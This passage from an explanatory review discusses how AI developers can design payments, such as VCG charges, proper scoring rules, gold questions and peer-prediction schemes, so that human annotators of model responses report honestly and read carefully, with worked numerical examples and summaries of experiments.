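VCG also tends to charge participants, while annotators expect wages. The developer could give everyone a fixed 50 cents per comparison and deduct any charge from it. Honesty would remain a dominant strategy, because the 50 cents doesn't depend on the report. But a contractor with no stake in the outcome would report valuing all outcomes equally and keep the 50 cents without reading anything, just as under flat pay. A developer can also pay annotators for their costs, as the households' organiser did, but like any auction for labels, this makes them honest only about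 their price.

Participants who care about the outcome can still mislead each other about facts. In the three-group example, suppose group 1 could persuade the others that B has a serious fault, lowering their values for B from 4 and 1 to 1 and 0. Group 1's charge would drop from 5 to 1, whether or not the fault existed. The VCG proof takes each participant's valuation as given and doesn't address the evidence behind it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly lists VCG-style training separately from peer prediction.

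Sun and colleagues' own examples therefore suit VCG much better than an annotation platform does. Departments, hospitals or organised groups of users who share a model are affected by the result. They know things about their own needs that the developer doesn't, they have budgets to pay from, and there may be few enough of them for the extra training runs to be affordable. However, the charges may not cover the cost of training. If all three groups had preferred A by 4, no single group would have changed the outcome and nobody would have owed anything.

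VCG would also suit questions whose answers the developer has no right to dictate, such as how cautious a shared assistant should be. Using it for a panel that represents the public would be more troubling, because a member who felt strongly about an issue would have to pay to say so, and a poor member might not be able to afford it.

### What honesty costs without money

If charging people is impractical or unfair, a developer can try to combine their feedback with a strategyproof method, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that this involves a tradeoff. Existing methods can do very badly when even one annotator is strategic. In the paper's example, that annotator claims to feel strongly about a feature of the output that nobody cares about, which shifts the whole model in the direction they want.

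*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that with k annotators, a strategyproof method, meaning one immune to such lies, can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof treats each possible model behaviour as a candidate in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between only two fixed candidates. Suppose a rule always follows the first of ten annotators, who values behaviour A at 1 and behaviour B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule picks A, which has an average value of 0.1, while B's average is 0.999. A rule limited to two candidates does just as badly when both are nearly worthless and a third is excellent.

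This is a worst case, and a method in the same paper does better under extra assumptions. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of a response, such as caution or detail, and then takes the median weight for each feature. If five annotators give caution weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the median and the average are 1. If the annotator with a weight of 3 claims a weight of 300, the average rises to 60.4 but the median stays at 1.

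Estimates from a limited number of labels are uncertain, so the method picks the model with the best worst-case result across all medians consistent with the data. This lets annotators gain slightly by lying, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator, provided the labels cover the range of what the model might do. The bound on the welfare lost has two parts. One shrinks as the number of annotators k grows, because the median then comes closer to the average. The other is proportional to k/√n, so a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many labels from each to keep it steady.

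The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. If more caution always meant less detail, an annotator might gain by misreporting their view of one to influence the other.

A median also ignores how strongly people feel. In the three-group example, two of the three groups prefer B, so the median favours B, although A is worth more in total. The median would still favour B if A were worth 60 to group 1 instead of 6. VCG can take strong feelings into account because it makes people pay to express them.

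A lottery can also remove the incentive to lie. If the developer picks one participant at random and follows their wishes, a false report can only hurt the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that such a lottery is strategyproof when people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. A separate vote on each question the model will face is also strategyproof. The developer doesn't have to draw lots for each answer, because a single trained model can reproduce the lottery's average effects exactly or almost exactly.

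The same paper shows that ordinary RLHF becomes this lottery if annotators always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference, and each provides the same share of the labels on every question. Exaggeration also leads to this lottery, because an annotator who inflates their preferences more and more ends up always picking their favourite and can't exaggerate any further.

Lotteries can also waste a lot of value. With equal odds, the three groups would get an average total of 5.3 instead of 6. If A were worth 60 to group 1, the average total would be 23.3 instead of 60. The paper proves that this loss has no limit, but finds only limited losses when it applies the lottery to preferences estimated from four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Lotteries lose a lot of value when a majority mildly opposes a small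 group with intense wishes, and these data had no such case. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

Developers could also reward accurate people with more influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that annotators want their opinions to count for as much as possible over many rounds of training. Each annotator states the probability that one response is better than the other. After the developer learns which response was in fact better, it updates the annotator's weight:

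new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α controls how fast the weights change. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.40 if they say 100%, so honesty protects their influence.

Whether a rule rewards honesty depends on its exact formula. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a cruder rule that awards a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The person who believes 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60%, but 0.6 for reporting 80% or more. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement with the majority have a different weakness, since annotators can gain weight by guessing what most people will say.

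Hao and Duan prove that, over time, the weighted opinion becomes nearly as accurate as that of the best single annotator. With N annotators and T rounds, its total extra squared error compared with that annotator is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). This guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. With 50 annotators and 100 weekly rounds, it allows an average extra squared error of 0.42 per round, while someone who answered 50% to everything would have a squared error of 0.25. Actual results may be much better than the guarantee, but the 2024 simulations used randomly generated opinions and outcomes, so they provide little evidence about real annotators.

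The assumption about motives is also debatable. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that people care about what the final model does, not about influence for its own sake. Someone with an agenda could answer routine questions accurately to build up a large weight, then use it on the few questions they care about. A contractor who only wants to be paid would care about the weight only if it affected their wages.

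Above all, these schemes require that the correct answer eventually becomes known. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience will reveal which response was better. The 2026 paper instead considers questions such as whether a road was congested, which a navigation company can check later against sensors in the road. According to the paper, such checks are not available for generic crowd work like that done on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

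## How can payment reward answers that can be checked?

A developer can sometimes check whether an annotator was right, for example by looking up a court case that a response cites or by running tests on code. If the developer knows the answer or will learn it later, pay can depend directly on accuracy. Lehmann considers such rules superior to payments based on other people's reports, because honesty is then a best choice whatever anyone else says. But most comparisons of AI responses have no trusted answer, so developers hide a few that do among the rest and base pay on those.

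### Why an honest 80% pays best

Suppose an annotator has read two responses and thinks there is an 80% chance that A is more accurate. The developer asks for this probability and will later learn which response is more accurate. A simple rule would pay a dollar times the probability the annotator gave to that response. Saying 80% would earn 80 cents if A is more accurate and 20 cents if it isn't, for an average of 68 cents. Saying 100% would earn a dollar or nothing, for an average of 80 cents, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

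The quadratic rule, or Brier rule, instead deducts the square of the error. Let q be the stated probability that A is more accurate, and let o be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The payment in dollars is

1 − (o − q)²

If the annotator's true belief is p, their average payment is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The annotator's statement affects only the last term, which is zero if q equals p and otherwise reduces the payment. For a belief of 80%, the payments are as follows.

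| Stated probability | Pay if A is more accurate | Pay if B is more accurate | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 60% | 84 cents | 64 cents | 80 cents |
| 80% | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
| 100% | $1 | 0 | 80 cents |

A proper scoring rule sets payments so that an annotator earns the most on average by reporting their true belief. This assumes that the annotator cares only about average pay, not about risk.

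The rule also rewards reading, but only weakly. An annotator who hasn't read the responses can honestly say 50% and earn 75 cents, 9 cents less than a reader who is 80% sure. If reading costs 20 cents, the developer has to multiply all the payments by more than 2.2 to make doing so worthwhile.

A developer who needs only a choice between A and B can use a simpler rule and pay a fixed bonus for a correct answer. Someone who is 80% sure of A is most likely to earn the bonus by picking A, so honesty is still the best choice. In the running example, careful reading raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%. Reading is worthwhile if 30% of the bonus exceeds 20 cents, so the bonus must be more than 67 cents.

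### Checking one task in ten

The developer needs to check only some of the answers. If it checks one comparison in ten, and annotators can't tell which, a bonus ten times as large gives them the same average reward for being right. In the example, the bonus would have to be more than $6.67 for each correct answer among the checked tasks. Lehmann gives the example of asking experts whether ten studies would replicate. A scoring rule can elicit honest answers about all ten as long as there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one.

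Rare checks leave the average cost unchanged but make an individual's pay less predictable. A careful reader who does 100 comparisons would earn about $53 in bonuses on average, whether the developer checked all of them or only ten. That total would typically vary by about $3 if the developer checked them all, and by about $8 if it checked ten.

Researchers already use rare checks with large stakes. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), participants each evaluated five candidates. One participant in ten received a bonus based on one randomly chosen evaluation. The bonus was $7 if that evaluation was correct and 50 cents if it wasn't. Each evaluation had a 1-in-50 chance of counting, so being right instead of wrong raised expected pay by 13 cents. In the running example, the same incentive would add about 4 cents to the expected pay for reading, a fifth of what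 reading costs.

Buyers rarely seem to make this calculation. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed how researchers pay participants in studies of people making decisions with AI. Of the 88 papers that described the parts of their payment scheme, 47 combined base pay with a bonus. The review found that researchers set the maximum bonus by rule of thumb.

### A bonus for passing hidden questions

Gold questions are often used only to filter data. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge answers about very long videos, made 10% of its human annotators' items trivial attention checks and discarded all ratings from anyone who failed. This protects the data, but annotators have a financial reason to be careful only if failing also reduces their pay or loses them future work.

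Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that guarantees the annotator base pay and offers a fixed bonus. The developer uses the annotator's answers to n gold questions to estimate how carefully they worked, and pays the bonus if the estimate clears a threshold. Liu and colleagues compare the developer's profit under this contract with its profit under an ideal one, in which it could observe the annotator's effort directly and pay just enough to compensate for it.

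If annotators never adjusted their effort, adding gold questions would quickly close the gap. Suppose a careful annotator has a 10% chance of failing a 25-question test through bad luck. If that risk falls exponentially with the number of questions, it drops to about 0.01% on a 100-question test.

But as the test becomes more accurate, annotators need less of a safety margin, so they have a reason to reduce their effort until their work is only just above the threshold. They stop when saving more effort would not be worth the extra risk of losing the bonus. Some risk of failing through bad luck therefore remains, and a risk-averse annotator has to be paid extra to accept it.

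Liu and colleagues prove that the gap therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Increasing n from 25 to 100 still leaves about 42% of the gap. There would be no gap for an annotator who is indifferent to risk.

In their companion paper on monitoring annotators, Liu and colleagues show that the gap closes faster if the developer pays for each correct answer instead of setting a pass mark. It then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter, and no other contract can achieve a faster rate. But a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over the quality an annotator aims for. The rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which contract is cheaper with 20 questions.

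### Choosing the gold questions

The same model implies that gold questions need nearly certain answers. If careful readers would split evenly on a pair, a "wrong" answer doesn't show whether the annotator read the pair. Gold questions also need to look like ordinary tasks. If they make up one task in ten, an annotator who can recognise them can read only those and collect every bonus for a tenth of the effort.

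Liu and colleagues suggest using a reward model to find suitable pairs. The developer selects the pairs where the model is most confident that one response is better, and experts can then remove any doubtful ones. In most of the six preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, the model's choice matched the existing label on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. However, the answer key could still contain the model's confident mistakes, and an annotator who read carefully enough to notice one would lose money for labeling it correctly.

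They tried the method with 90 people on Prolific. Each participant saw nine pairs of responses to prompts about topics such as smuggling and cyberbullying, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. For 45 participants, these were ordinary-looking pairs for which a reward model gave the correct answer a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added line identifying each as an attention check and stating which response to select. Everyone received base pay, plus a bonus of half that amount if they got both gold questions right. The task description mentioned the bonus and warned that the check would look similar to the other questions.

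Liu and colleagues then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

They conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions better distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. That is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only four points. Even if each group had split evenly between passes and fails, chance alone would typically change that difference by about five points.

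Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Two gold questions are too few to set someone's pay, since a person who answers by flipping a coin has a one in four chance of passing both. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

### Paying for consistent answers

A developer short of pairs with certain answers can instead base pay on the repeat test described earlier, as the companion paper proposes.

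Suppose the developer repeats one pair in ten and pays a bonus each time an annotator gives the same answer again. If someone who reads everything matches 95% of the time and someone who flips a coin matches 50% of the time, a bonus above $4.89 makes reading worth the effort, including the effort of reading the repeats. This bonus can be lower than the $6.67 for correct answers because careful and careless annotators differ more in how often they match themselves than in how often they are right.

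Repeats also compare well with expert checks on close calls. If a careful annotator and an expert each have an 80% chance of preferring A, they will agree only 68% of the time, while someone flipping a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues used estimated preferences from four datasets to calculate how each way of paying affects a developer's profit. Paying for consistency generally came closer to the ideal contract than paying for agreement with an expert, especially in the dataset with the most close calls.

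These results leave out shortcuts, such as always picking the longer response, that produce perfect matches without any reading. An annotator who recognises a repeated pair can also copy their previous answer.

### Rewarding "I'm not sure"

Ordinary pay per task encourages unsure annotators to guess, which can do harm. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed a payment rule to guide when annotators answer and when they skip. In one version, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three hidden gold questions the annotator gets right. Answering "I'm not sure" leaves the reward unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

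With doubling, answering multiplies a worker's expected reward by twice their chance of being right, so they gain by answering only if they are more than 50% sure. To set a different confidence threshold T, the buyer multiplies the reward by 1/T for each correct answer. A choice between two responses needs a threshold above 50%, because a worker is always at least 50% sure of one of them. At a threshold of 75%, each correct answer raises the reward by a third.

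Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that both makes workers answer exactly when their confidence exceeds the threshold and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every gold question they attempt wrong. It also pays little for guessing. Suppose the three gold questions have two options each and the maximum reward is 80 cents. A worker who guesses all three can expect 10 cents, and one who is 80% sure of each can expect 41 cents. If the buyer instead split the 80 cents equally among the three questions, these workers could expect 40 and 64 cents, respectively.

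The worker who is 80% sure also has a 49% chance of getting nothing under doubling, so the rule is reasonable only if careful people almost never miss the gold questions.

Shah and Zhou tested two versions of the rule on Mechanical Turk, using nine tasks involving images, text or speech. One version let workers skip questions, and the other also asked how confident they were. A third group had to answer every question and received a fixed amount for each correct answer. Each combination of task and payment rule had 35 workers.

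Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. Their majority votes were also more accurate in most cases, often with half as many errors or fewer. But these workers had both a new payment rule and the option to skip, so the experiment can't show how much the payment rule contributed. Shah and Zhou called the tests preliminary and didn't expect workers to fully understand the rule after a few tasks.

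*Believing without Seeing* (2025) used a gentler scheme. Participants judged answers from AI models that interpret images, gaining 10 cents for each correct judgment and losing 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "unsure" had no effect on the bonus, and the total bonus could not fall below zero. That floor is fair to workers, but it weakens their incentive to admit uncertainty. If it applies to the final total, someone with a 50% chance of being right on each of ten questions can expect to earn about 12 cents by guessing on all of them, but nothing by truthfully answering "unsure".

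### When bonuses improve the work

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to do better work. The form of payment did affect quality, because a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per item.

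*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested when a bonus for accuracy helps. Each of four tasks paid 50 cents, and some workers could earn another dollar by reaching a target.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did people who spent longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1.3 more typos found | Yes |
| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers | Yes |
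| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No |

A bonus can improve results only on tasks where more effort leads to better work. The workers transcribing handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those transcribing speech were only 75.4% accurate, but they may have been unable to make out the remaining words however hard they listened. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better.

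The size of the bonus and the target for earning it both affected how well workers did. A 5-cent bonus for finding typos had little or no effect. Workers improved when they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others had found, although the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A 100% target produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

An unconditional extra dollar improved proofreading as much as the bonus did, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. The extra dollar probably worked because workers feared having their work rejected and tried harder when they had more to lose. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos on average. Flat pay on Mechanical Turk therefore already came with a threat of rejection, unlike the flat pay in the running example.

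A newer experiment comes closer to the work of checking AI responses. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Prolific participants to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The experiment focused on sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

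The bonus made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it (not statistically significant). On sentences the AI fact-checker had got wrong, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but that result was barely significant and was one of several comparisons. Showing people the fact-checker's search results and selected evidence, without its verdict, worked better, raising accuracy to 73.3% with no bonus.

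The 80% target may have been too high for most participants to reach. Jain and colleagues also told everyone why the work mattered and asked them to put quality ahead of speed, so many may already have been trying hard. Either way, a bonus that would in theory make careful reading worthwhile may do little for people who lack the evidence to judge what they read.

### What an answer key leaves out

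Gold questions need nearly certain answers, which limits what they can test. Suppose an annotator who skims each pair spends 5 cents' worth of effort and gets 98% of the gold questions right, while one who reads carefully spends 20 cents' worth and gets them all right. Even if every task were a gold question, the bonus would have to exceed $7.50 per correct answer to make careful reading worthwhile. The skimmer may do much worse on ordinary pairs, where the better response is harder to identify, but scores on the gold questions won't show it.

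A chatbot could probably pass the gold questions too. If a developer picks them because a reward model predicts the answer with high confidence, they will tend to be questions that AI models answer correctly. An annotator could then earn the bonus by pasting everything into a chatbot without reading it.

Annotators can also learn to recognise gold questions, especially if the developer reuses them. Liu and colleagues warn that a small set of these questions is vulnerable to attack, and cite research on how annotators could defeat such checks by colluding. Replacing the questions regularly helps, but someone has to find and verify new ones.

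Deliberate distortion on contested questions is even harder to catch. An annotator who wants AI models to be more cautious can get a perfect score on the gold questions by answering them honestly, then pick the cautious response whenever reasonable people might disagree. A scoring rule can't catch this either, because the developer has no correct answer to compare with the annotator's choice.

An answer key for contested questions would help only if annotators are supposed to apply the company's policy. If they are supposed to report their own views, paying them to match the key would give anyone who disagreed with the designers a reason to lie.

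## How can payment reward answers that nobody can check?

Peer prediction compares one annotator's report with other annotators' reports on the same response, so the developer doesn't need a trusted answer. Two people who read the same response tend to notice related things, so one careful report helps predict another, while a random click does not. The simplest peer payment is a bonus for agreement, but it can reward people for hiding what they found. Theorists have fixed this in several ways, each requiring a new assumption.

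### Paying people to agree

Output agreement pays a bonus when two annotators give the same answer. Lehmann traces the method to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish published in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same label, which produced cheap labels for training AI. The game banned some words and paired players at random to make collusion harder.

In the running example, a careful annotator picks the better response 80% of the time. Two careful annotators are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of comparisons. Someone who clicks at random agrees with a careful annotator 50% of the time. Reading the responses therefore raises the chance of earning a bonus for agreement by 18 percentage points, and the bonus must exceed $1.11 to cover 20 cents' worth of effort. A bonus for correct answers only had to exceed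 67 cents, because a trusted answer is a more reliable check than another annotator's answer.

The running example doesn't show one problem, because its left-hand and right-hand responses are equally likely to be better. Suppose instead that annotators check single responses for factual errors, and that a careful reader finds an error in 20% of them. Errors are easy to miss, so when one careful reader finds an error, a second has only a 40% chance of finding one too. When the first finds nothing, the second has a 15% chance of finding an error.

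An annotator who finds an error has a 40% chance of matching the other annotator if they report it, and a 60% chance if they say there is no error. The bonus therefore gives them a reason to hide the error the developer wanted to find. Lehmann describes a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Output agreement rewards people for guessing the majority's answer, so it encourages honesty only when each person's own view is also the one the others are most likely to hold.

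If everyone colludes by always picking the left-hand response, as described earlier, each person earns $1.11 every time. Two careful annotators earn about 75 cents on average and put in 20 cents' worth of effort.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a rule that protects people who expect to be in the minority. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes it in two steps. The developer first turns each annotator's report into a prediction of a second annotator's report. It then pays for that prediction using a proper scoring rule, which compares the prediction with what the second annotator reported.

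In the error-checking example, a report of "error" becomes a prediction that the second annotator has a 40% chance of reporting one. A report of "no error" becomes a prediction of 15%. The quadratic rule from the previous section then gives these payments:

| Report | Prediction | Pay if the second annotator reports an error | Pay if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 40% | 64 cents | 84 cents |
| No error | 15% | 28 cents | 98 cents |

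An annotator who has found an error expects 76 cents for reporting it and 70 cents for hiding it. One who has found nothing expects 87 cents for saying so and 81 cents for inventing an error. Because the scoring rule is proper, honesty earns the higher expected payment in both cases, as long as the second annotator is also honest.

This adds the assumption that the developer knows the 40% and 15% figures and that annotators believe them too. The developer could estimate them from earlier work, but only if it already trusted that work. The figures are also averages over many errors. Suppose an annotator spots an obscure mistake that only one careful reader in five would notice. Their estimate would be 20%, which is closer to 15% than to 40%, so answering "no error" pays better.

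The rule also gives annotators little reason to read. If the others are honest, an annotator who answers "no error" every time can expect almost 84 cents, compared with 85 cents for an honest reader. Reading earns an annotator only 1.25 cents more, so the developer would have to multiply all the payments by more than 16 to cover 20 cents' worth of effort.

If everyone answers "no error" without reading, they all earn 98 cents. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that when two annotators do a single task with two possible answers and are asked nothing else, any truthful payment rule has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. Kong and colleagues show that with more annotators, a developer who knows the prior probabilities can generally design the payments so that honesty pays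 more than any other equilibrium.

### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, gets the missing probabilities from the annotators. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. A person who gives answer k receives the score

ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ_j x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j)

where x̄_j is the share of people who actually gave answer j, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k, y_j is this person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight.

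The first term rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of annotators report an error in a response. Those who report it predicted that 40% would, and the rest predicted 15%, so the geometric mean of all the predictions is about 20%. The minority who report the error each score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40, while the majority who say "no error" each score about −0.09, because that answer is less common than predicted.

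This gives people a reason to be honest because they reasonably treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who has found an error expects 40% of the others to find it, but knows that those who found nothing will predict only 15%, and so expects "error" to be more common than the group predicts. Someone who has found nothing can reason the same way about "no error". The second term scores the predictions, and is highest when a person's prediction matches the actual shares.

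If α is 1, the whole group's scores add up to zero, so a developer would have to add base pay to avoid charging some annotators. A harder problem is that the proof of honesty requires an unlimited number of respondents. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that large groups are impractical because the cost of crowd work rises with the number of reports on each task. Kong and colleagues add that the proof shows only that honesty pays at least as much as other equilibria, so some may pay equally well.

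Witkowski and Parkes published a version in 2012 that needs only three annotators when there are two possible answers. It takes the second annotator's prediction, moves it up or down according to the first annotator's answer, and scores the result against the third annotator's answer. The first annotator also earns a score for their own prediction. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh note that annotators can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that buyers will adopt any rule that asks for predictions, because such questions are awkward to present and people reason badly about probabilities.

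### Paying more for rare matches

The peer truth serum goes back to asking for answers alone. It pays for a match, as output agreement does, but pays more if the answer is rare:

payment for a match = c / (usual share of that answer)

If c is 80 cents, two annotators who both report an error receive $4 each, because only 20% of reports say "error". Two who both say "no error" receive $1 each.

| What the annotator found | Expected pay for "error" | Expected pay for "no error" |
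|---|---|---|
| An error | $1.60 | 60 cents |
| No error | 60 cents | 85 cents |
| Did not read | 80 cents | 80 cents |

Honest readers earn $1.00 on average, 20 cents more than someone who doesn't read can expect from either answer. A value of c just above 80 cents therefore makes reading worthwhile.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes the peer truth serum as a generalisation of output agreement that needs a weaker assumption about what people believe. A person who has found an error only needs to think that another annotator is more likely to report it (40% in the example) than they would have thought if they had found nothing (15%). They don't need to think that most others will report it.

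The developer now needs to know how common each answer usually is, but not how one annotator's answer changes the likelihood of another's. It can't treat the usual shares as fixed, though. If it keeps paying $4 for matching reports of "error", everyone can report errors in everything and collect $4 each time. If it recalculates the shares from the latest reports, doing this makes "error" the only answer, and a match pays 80 cents. According to Shnayder and colleagues, Radanovic and others proved in 2016 that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium of such a rule, but only with enough people to estimate the shares accurately.

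### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

Annotators usually do many similar tasks, and Dasgupta and Ghosh use this to separate informed agreement from blind agreement. In the simplest version, the developer picks one comparison that two annotators have both done, then two other comparisons, one from each annotator's work. An annotator gains a point if both annotators gave the same answer on the shared comparison, and loses a point if their answers to the other two comparisons match.

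If both annotators always answer "left", they gain a point on the shared comparison and lose it on the unrelated ones. The table shows the average scores in the running example, assuming the better response is equally likely to appear on the left or the right.

| What the two annotators do | Match on the same comparison | Match on different comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
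| One reads, the other clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One reads, the other always picks left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always pick left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both read, then report the opposite | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

An answer that doesn't depend on the comparison is as likely to match the other annotator's answer to a different comparison as their answer to the same one, so its average score is zero whatever the other annotator does.

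Using more of each annotator's work makes the score less erratic. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a version for two people, a and b, who have both answered the same N questions:

score = (1/N) Σ_i [a_i = b_i] − (1/(N(N−1))) Σ_{i≠j} [a_i = b_j]

Each bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose one annotator answers left, right, left, right, and the other answers left, right, right, right. They match on three of the four comparisons, or 75%. There are 12 ways to pair one annotator's answer with the other's answer to a different comparison, and five of those pairs match, or about 42%. The score is the difference, 0.33.

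Reading gains an annotator 0.18 points on average, so a point must be worth more than $1.11 to make reading worthwhile, as with output agreement. But a careful annotator now earns only about 20 cents on average. In the simplest version, their score is −1 on 16% of comparisons. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point to every payment so that nobody owes money.

They prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if annotators differ in ability. They also show that this is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance of including a trusted annotator who works carefully and the payments are large enough. The developer doesn't have to know who the trusted annotators are. But the payments could be expensive. If an annotator expects one partner in ten to be trustworthy and the rest to click at random, a point must be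 worth more than $11.11 to make reading worthwhile.

The rule assumes that careful annotators are right more often than wrong and that they don't know who their partners are. It also assumes that the tasks look alike until someone examines them. If annotators can see at a glance which response is longer, they can all pick that one and earn points for matching without judging quality.

### More than two possible answers

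Subtracting chance agreement can fail when some answers are close in meaning. Suppose annotators choose from four answers, ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". The table shows how often two careful readers hold each pair of views.

| First reader's view | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
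| A slightly better | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| B slightly better | 5% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| B much better | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

If both raters report honestly, their answers match 34% of the time on the same comparison and 25% of the time on different ones, so the average score is 0.09. If both replace "slightly" with "much", their answers match 66% of the time on the same comparison and 50% of the time on different ones, so the average score rises to 0.16 and they earn more by exaggerating.

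Shnayder and colleagues repair this with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. For each pair of answers i and j, it asks whether two people give that pair on the same task more often than chance would produce:

Δ_ij = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

The rule counts i and j as a match whenever Δ_ij is positive. In the table, every cell would hold 6.25% by chance, so any two answers that favour the same response count as a match. Honest annotators now score 0.16, and exaggerating neither raises nor lowers their score, because the rule treats "slightly" and "much" alike.

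Under this guarantee, which Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the task pays less. Some strategies that do depend on the task, such as giving the same answer for "slightly" and "much", may pay as much as honesty.

Related answers are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The simpler rule's guarantee holds only if one person's answer makes a second person less likely to give each different answer. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met this condition, and none of those with more grades did. The Correlated Agreement rule's weaker guarantee applied to all the questions. For about half, the rule could also distinguish every grade from its neighbours.

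The developer needs to know which answers tend to occur together, but not how often. It can estimate this from the annotators' own reports by splitting the tasks into two halves and using each half to set the matching rules for the other. This requires each annotator to complete many tasks. The proof's bound on the number of tasks grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two possible answers to four multiplies the bound by eight.

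### What the payments measure

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give a common explanation for many of these rules. Each payment estimates how much one person's report reveals about another's. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

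Here X and Y are the two reports. If they are unrelated, P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

In the running example, the reports of two careful annotators share 0.096 bits of information. A choice between two equally likely answers holds one bit, so knowing one annotator's answer removes about a tenth of the uncertainty about the other's. If one annotator reads only half the comparisons and guesses on the rest, the shared information falls to 0.023 bits, and if either reads nothing, it falls to zero.

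Honest reporting does well under such a measure because an annotator learns about the other annotator's report only through the task they both examined. Guessing, merging answers or ignoring what they saw cannot make their own report more informative about the other's than their original observation was. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

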